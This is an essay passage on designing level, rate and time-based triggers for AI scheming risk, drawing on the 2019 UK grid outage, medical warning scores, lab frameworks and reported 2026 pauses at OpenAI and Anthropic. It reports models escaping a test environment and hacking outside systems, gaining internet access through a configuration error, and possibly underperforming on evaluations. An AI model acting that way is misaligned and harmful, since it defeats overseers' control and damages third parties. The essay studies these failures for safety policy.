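The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, describes what happened after lightning struck a transmission line just before 5 p.m. Within about a second, small generators whose relays respond to voltage shifts disconnected about 150 MW. The Hornsea wind farm lost 737 MW and the Little Barford gas power station lost 244 MW. The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, and rate relays disconnected an estimated 350–430 MW more, which Ofgem considers unnecessary. This brought the total loss to about 1,500 MW, while the operator had backup for 1,000 MW.

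The backup stopped the frequency's fall at 49.1 Hz. About a minute after the lightning, Little Barford lost another 210 MW. At 49 Hz, level relays on other small generators probably disconnected about 200 MW more, perhaps because some owners had not adopted a newer setting of 47 Hz. When the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz, another level trigger cut off 1.15 million customers as a last resort. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

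The rate relays made the event worse, but customers would probably have lost power without them. National Grid ESO (2020), the grid operator at the time, puts the loss from the two large generators alone at 1,378 MW. Little Barford's staff shut down 187 MW of that after the customers had lost power, but the remaining 1,191 MW still exceeded the backup. The trade magazine Utility Week also reports that the power cut would probably have happened anyway.

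Ofgem describes another scenario in which the relays would have mattered more. A fault on a line near Saltend could have disconnected generators supplying 969 MW, which the backup could have covered. But small generators with voltage relays would have disconnected too, the frequency would have fallen faster and set off the rate relays, and the total loss would have reached at least 1,600 MW.

Level triggers caused trouble as well, since either kind of trigger can fail if its setting is badly chosen. Automatic protection on 29 trains shut them down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 needed a technician to restart them.

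### Loosening the relays

The network companies had recommended a new setting in 2014 for sites of at least 5 MW. Most would disconnect at 1 Hz per second, eight times the old rate, and only after a half-second delay. Older generators that spin in step with the grid could use 0.5 Hz per second. Electricity North West's *The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* (2019) describes a wider programme to change the protection at about 50,000 sites totalling 15 GW. After the power cut, National Grid ESO wanted the programme to show that fewer generators would trip in a similar event. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* gives an August 2022 deadline for the new settings.

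Looser settings make it more likely that a relay misses a real island. The network companies judged the added risk to people and network equipment acceptable, but recommended separate assessments for generators that spin in step with the grid. Even a sensitive rate relay can miss an island if its supply and demand match. The companies had heard of a case in Spain of solar panels keeping an isolated section running for some time.

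They also describe a method in which the switch that isolates a section signals the generator directly, without relying on speed. This is more reliable but costs more. It resembles Apollo Research's advice to test for the dangerous ability directly.

The grid now runs with less inertia. NESO reduced the minimum from 140 to 120 GVA.s in 2024 and estimates that this saved over £200 million by January 2025. It then proposed 102 GVA.s, which would keep frequency from changing faster than 0.5 Hz per second after the largest expected loss. In December 2025, Ofgem withheld approval and asked for more detail on the assumptions (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025). Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, broadly supported lower inertia but found that NESO had not dealt clearly enough with local variations that might still set off rate relays.

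### What made a rate useful

A rate helped most where the level could not yet show the problem. In the first second after a power station fails, the grid's frequency is still close to 50 Hz, but how fast it is falling already indicates how much power the grid has lost. With PSA, velocity added little to what the level already showed. Scheming precursors could resemble either case. To find out, developers would have to check whether past jumps in scores predicted anything that the scores themselves did not, and they have no outcomes to check against.

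The grid also shows that a rapid change can be real and still trigger the wrong response. The frequency was falling fast on 9 August, but the relays could not distinguish a national shortage from an island (a section cut off from the main grid), and the two require opposite actions. The rise in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 was similarly hard to act on because its cause was unclear.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms in all three fields. The new relays wait half a second, Churpek and colleagues' slope used several readings, and Loeb and colleagues looked for two fast rises. Confirmation is much slower for AI, since four readings taken eight hours apart span one day, while four model generations released four months apart span a year. In the earlier speed-up series, the rate trigger would lose its whole head start if it waited for a second fast rise, just as it did with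 averaging.

### How far the comparison reaches

Churpek and colleagues could detect small differences because they had thousands of patients who deteriorated and many more who did not. AI developers have no comparable sets of models known to have schemed harmfully and models known not to have. Without both, nobody can calculate an AUC for a scheming trigger. Even if the outcomes were known, the three jumps in Google DeepMind's published series would be too few to show whether the rate added anything to the level.

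A doctor who follows a rule with thousands of patients can judge it by its average results, but a developer may apply a trigger only a dozen times, to models trained in different ways, so model generations can't be treated as repeated trials. A model may also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which has no counterpart in a PSA test.

The medical results also leave the main argument for rate triggers, that they warn earlier, largely untested. Vickers and colleagues asked whether velocity helps detect cancer in men, and Churpek and colleagues asked which patients would deteriorate. An AUC measures how well a method ranks patients by risk, but not how early it warns. A rate trigger could rank models no better than a level trigger and still fire one model generation earlier.

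## Rules that combine score and speed, and the responses they start

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of trigger. It can respond when either one fires, or only when both do. It can also estimate how long the score will take to reach the danger level T, and respond when that is no longer than the response time τ plus the gap between tests, Δ:

respond when (T − S) / r ≤ τ + Δ

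Here S is the latest score and r is its growth rate. The rule is the lead-time formula used as a trigger, so it needs a value for T.

### Three rules on one series

In the invented series below, T is 60, the trigger level L is 40, and the rate trigger fires when the score rises by more than 10 points in a generation. Generations are four months apart and the response takes twelve months, so the time rule fires when the estimate is 16 months or less.

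| Generation | Score | Rise | Estimated time to T | Either | Both | Time rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | no | no | no |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 17 months | fires | no | no |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 90 months | no | no | no |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 32 months | no | no | no |
| 5 | 27 | 7 | 19 months | no | no | no |
| 6 | 35 | 8 | 13 months | no | no | fires |
| 7 | 44 | 9 | 7 months | fires | no | fires |
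| 8 | 55 | 11 | 2 months | fires | fires | fires |
| 9 | 66 | 11 | passed | – | – | – |

A twelve-month response has to start by generation 6, which is when the time rule fires. The "both" rule fires too late, at generation 8, when only four months are left. The "either" rule fires at generation 2, 16 months earlier than necessary, because of a jump that doesn't last. If the developer treats that as a false alarm and stands down, the rule doesn't fire again until generation 7, which is too late.

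Worse, the "both" rule never fires if a score climbs by 10 points or less in every generation, even after the score has passed T.

The series flatters the time rule, because growth changes gradually and the developer knows T. If T were really 50, generation 8 would pass it, and a developer still calculating with 60 would get eight months of warning instead of twelve. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If S′ is the previous score, the condition in this example works out as

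5S − 4S′ ≥ 60

so errors in the two scores count five times and four times over. Suppose the true score is 20 and grows by 5 points per generation, which puts T 32 months away. With an error of 4.6 points in each score, as on a test of 100 tasks, the chances of a false alarm are:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Either | 22% |
| Both | almost none |
| Time rule, using the latest rise | 25% |
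| Time rule, using the average of the last two rises | 11% |

Averaging doesn't delay the time rule on this series, and the rule still fires at generation 6. A developer with no usable estimate of T could apply the step-risk formula instead and respond when the next generation looks too risky.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's policy allows it to move its alert thresholds, which sit below the critical levels, or test more often when progress speeds up. This is the closest any company policy comes to a time rule. In the invented series, the time rule sets the threshold at 40 when growth is 5 points per generation and at 28 when growth is 8. Generation 6 scores 35, so it would trigger an alert even though it is below the original threshold.

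When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on security and deployment safeguards. But if the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold, which in practice would usually mean raising it. Allowing this makes sense because a threshold that every new model reaches soon stops being informative. The weakness is that the company deciding whether the alert was a false alarm also wants to release the model.

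The Stealth and Situational Awareness level has no alert threshold, so Google DeepMind is not obliged to start preparing for it at any lower score. The company uses early warning tests to judge how close a model is to that level, and faster progress could lead it to run them more often. The framework also lets the company wait until a model has reached a level before choosing specific safeguards, and the time spent choosing adds to the response time.

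### Forethought's two warning signs

An "either" rule appears in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, not scheming as such. Forethought would treat an AI system as very dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. The company should pause development when it sees either of two earlier signs, unless it already has strong protections:

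- It makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause.
- Its AI systems can do many AI research tasks by themselves, for example five out of ten in a test.

The first sign is a rate trigger with a condition on the cause. If the computing power a company needed for a given ability used to halve every year, the sign would be an eightfold reduction within 18 months. The second sign is a level trigger, which Forethought added because progress could suddenly speed up from less than double its earlier pace to triple before anyone had measured 18 months of it. The test has to be easy enough that a model that fails it almost certainly could not triple the pace.

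Forethought handles noise by requiring a larger speed-up when the cause is less certain. Three years' worth of progress is unlikely to be a fluke, but one year's worth in six months is enough if AI is very likely the cause. If nobody knows the cause, the company should still pause while it finds out. Pausing to investigate is a better response to an ambiguous rise than ignoring it or assuming the worst, and it would suit a scheming trigger too.

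The rule depends on measurements that companies would have to make every two months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures for the public: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These could help show whether AI is accelerating progress, but none of them directly measures the speed of progress.

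### Matching the response to the cost of error

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of responding when there was no need, and B the harm that the response prevents when there was. Responding is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

The table uses invented costs.

| Response | C | B | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another round of tests | 1 | 100 | 1% |
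| A research programme | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Keeping the model off sensitive tasks | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Halting development | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

If real accelerations occurred in one period out of ten, about 23% of the alarms from the acceleration detector that Ho and colleagues built would be correct. That is reliable enough to justify every response in the table except the halt. This supports funding research in response to a noisy early signal while waiting for better evidence before stopping development.

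But the conclusion depends on the size of B. If a halt would prevent 5,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, it becomes worthwhile at 9%, so the same alarm justifies it. People who expect a scheming system to cause a catastrophe can therefore accept the formula and still want to halt on weak evidence.

They can also object that research without caution may finish too late. Anthropic had this problem with biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it supported a long laboratory trial to find out how dangerous they were, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. In the invented series, a 20-month research programme that starts at generation 6 ends eight months after generation 9 is due. Unless the developer delays generation 9, it will have a model past T before it has any results.

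The objection is sound, but it doesn't require a halt on the day the research starts. The developer could continue with generations 7 and 8, then hold generation 9 for eight months. If the research had started at generation 2, in response to the signal that looked like a false alarm, it would have finished with eight months to spare. Early research on weak evidence can therefore make a later halt shorter or unnecessary. But the developer has to decide in advance which score it will not pass until the research is done. Otherwise, it will be making that decision when it already has a finished plan for the next model and a competitor close behind.

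The "either" rule suits research and extra testing, because starting these late does more harm than a false alarm. The time rule suits precautions with a known response time. For a halt, a level trigger close to the best estimate of T is safer than the "both" rule, which gives few false alarms but would not fire if the score climbed slowly past T.

### What set off OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times in 2026, and the reasons differed.

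In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This response was triggered by an incident rather than a test score, although misjudged ability contributed to it. A Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, says OpenAI took about a week to discover the break-in. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the company had monitors that could detect a model's intentions, but had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the system.

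A level trigger fired on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model is at that threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. As with Google DeepMind's tracked level, uncertainty was a reason for caution.

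OpenAI gave three reasons for the pause it announced on 18 August: the Hugging Face incident, Astra's possible Critical rating and rapid progress in its internal research. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman recalls a promise to act if capabilities "were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The newsletter The Deep View adds that the most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected, and that Altman did not blame a single incident.

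Altman's reason compares two speeds, so it is the closest OpenAI came to a rate trigger. But the company had not set a trigger speed in advance and published no measurement of either speed, so this was a judgement that used speed as evidence.

Another incident led to the September pause. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told Mills that it would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards and alignment. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted in October after the company tightened security and barred internet access. Tying the restart to safeguards makes sense, since a model's abilities do not shrink during a pause.

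Anthropic followed a similar course. In mid-August it argued that the safeguards described in its risk report made a pause unnecessary, but by early September it had paused some training after its agents hacked outside systems, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Incidents set off two of OpenAI's four stops, a level trigger set off one, and the fourth had several causes. None of the stops came from a precursor score for scheming. Incidents are persuasive because nobody can dismiss them as a quirk of a test, but they give no warning before the harm they reveal.

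OpenAI reported that these responses caused great expense and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These are real examples of C, and they give a company a motive to avoid setting off its own triggers.

### How a rule can be gamed or worn down

Developers can most easily avoid a per-generation rate trigger by splitting one large release into several small ones. Under its framework, Google DeepMind partly addresses this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so two gains of 6 points count as 12 by the second release. However, the comparison relies on general features such as size and benchmark results, so an increase in stealth could go undetected.

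A developer can also let the baseline drift. Suppose a score gains 8 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 18 in the third. A trigger set at double the previous year's gain never fires, because each gain is only 1.5 times the last, while a trigger set at double the first year's gain fires in the third year. Forethought's fixed 2020–23 baseline prevents this drift, as does Anthropic's comparison with its fastest sustained progress before AI gave significant help.

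Level triggers have a weakness too, because a company can change the levels. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels, so the old requirements for those levels never took effect. It explained that preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. This explanation is candid and probably correct. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, days after Astra had triggered the Critical threshold. OpenAI had already gone beyond the old rules in some respects, so the revision may well make them stricter.

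Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a justified revision from a convenient one. Forethought's proposal includes a useful safeguard against convenient revisions. A company that decides an alarm was false and continues must review that decision every month for six months and create a new test that would make it pause, so it is never left without one. The proposal's recommended limit on how fast a company advances is weaker, because the company could exceed it to keep up with a less cautious competitor, or adopt a new policy with a higher limit. In a close race, most companies could probably claim the first exception.

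Even if a trigger works, the response can weaken. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield consider rules that would limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They warn that companies may relabel such work to escape the limit, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. The most robust definition would count everything a company does, but it would also discourage safety research, which is often the response a trigger is supposed to start.

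Finally, a company without a fixed rule can present any pause as a safety measure. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that, after the August announcement, some online commentators suggested companies might use safety as an excuse when training runs were going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so. If it had published a trigger and a score, outsiders could have checked its reason for pausing.

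### Proposed limits on capability

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree in advance on how far AI may exceed human ability, and have safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The proposals concern general capability, not scheming, but they raise the same questions about levels, speed and measurement.

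This is a series of level triggers, each of which halts progress until the company has met a condition. It sets no speed limit, but it controls speed indirectly, because capability can advance only as fast as the evidence for the safeguards. This moving limit resembles the adaptive cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo favour. Like any movable limit, it has the weakness that somebody has to decide when confidence has grown enough.

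Pachocki had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's own loss curve. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, listed in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026): loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the figure by changing how they train or test, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

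Kaplan's examples compare loss with the AECI, the capability index behind Anthropic's slope ratio.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
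| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained 10 points, or about nine months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, with almost no change in loss. Neither a level trigger nor a rate trigger on loss would have detected the gain. The OpenAI models are a stronger counterexample. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

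The same objection applies to any single precursor score for scheming. If a trigger covers only one kind of test, developers have an incentive, whether or not they act on it deliberately, to make progress that the test doesn't measure. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, how much AI speeds up AI research, and the ability to evade monitoring. Only the last, which is close to stealth, targets an ability that scheming requires.

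Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so loss figures are not directly comparable between companies. Companies would need a common test before they could set a common fixed limit, but they could compare how fast their losses were falling without that test.
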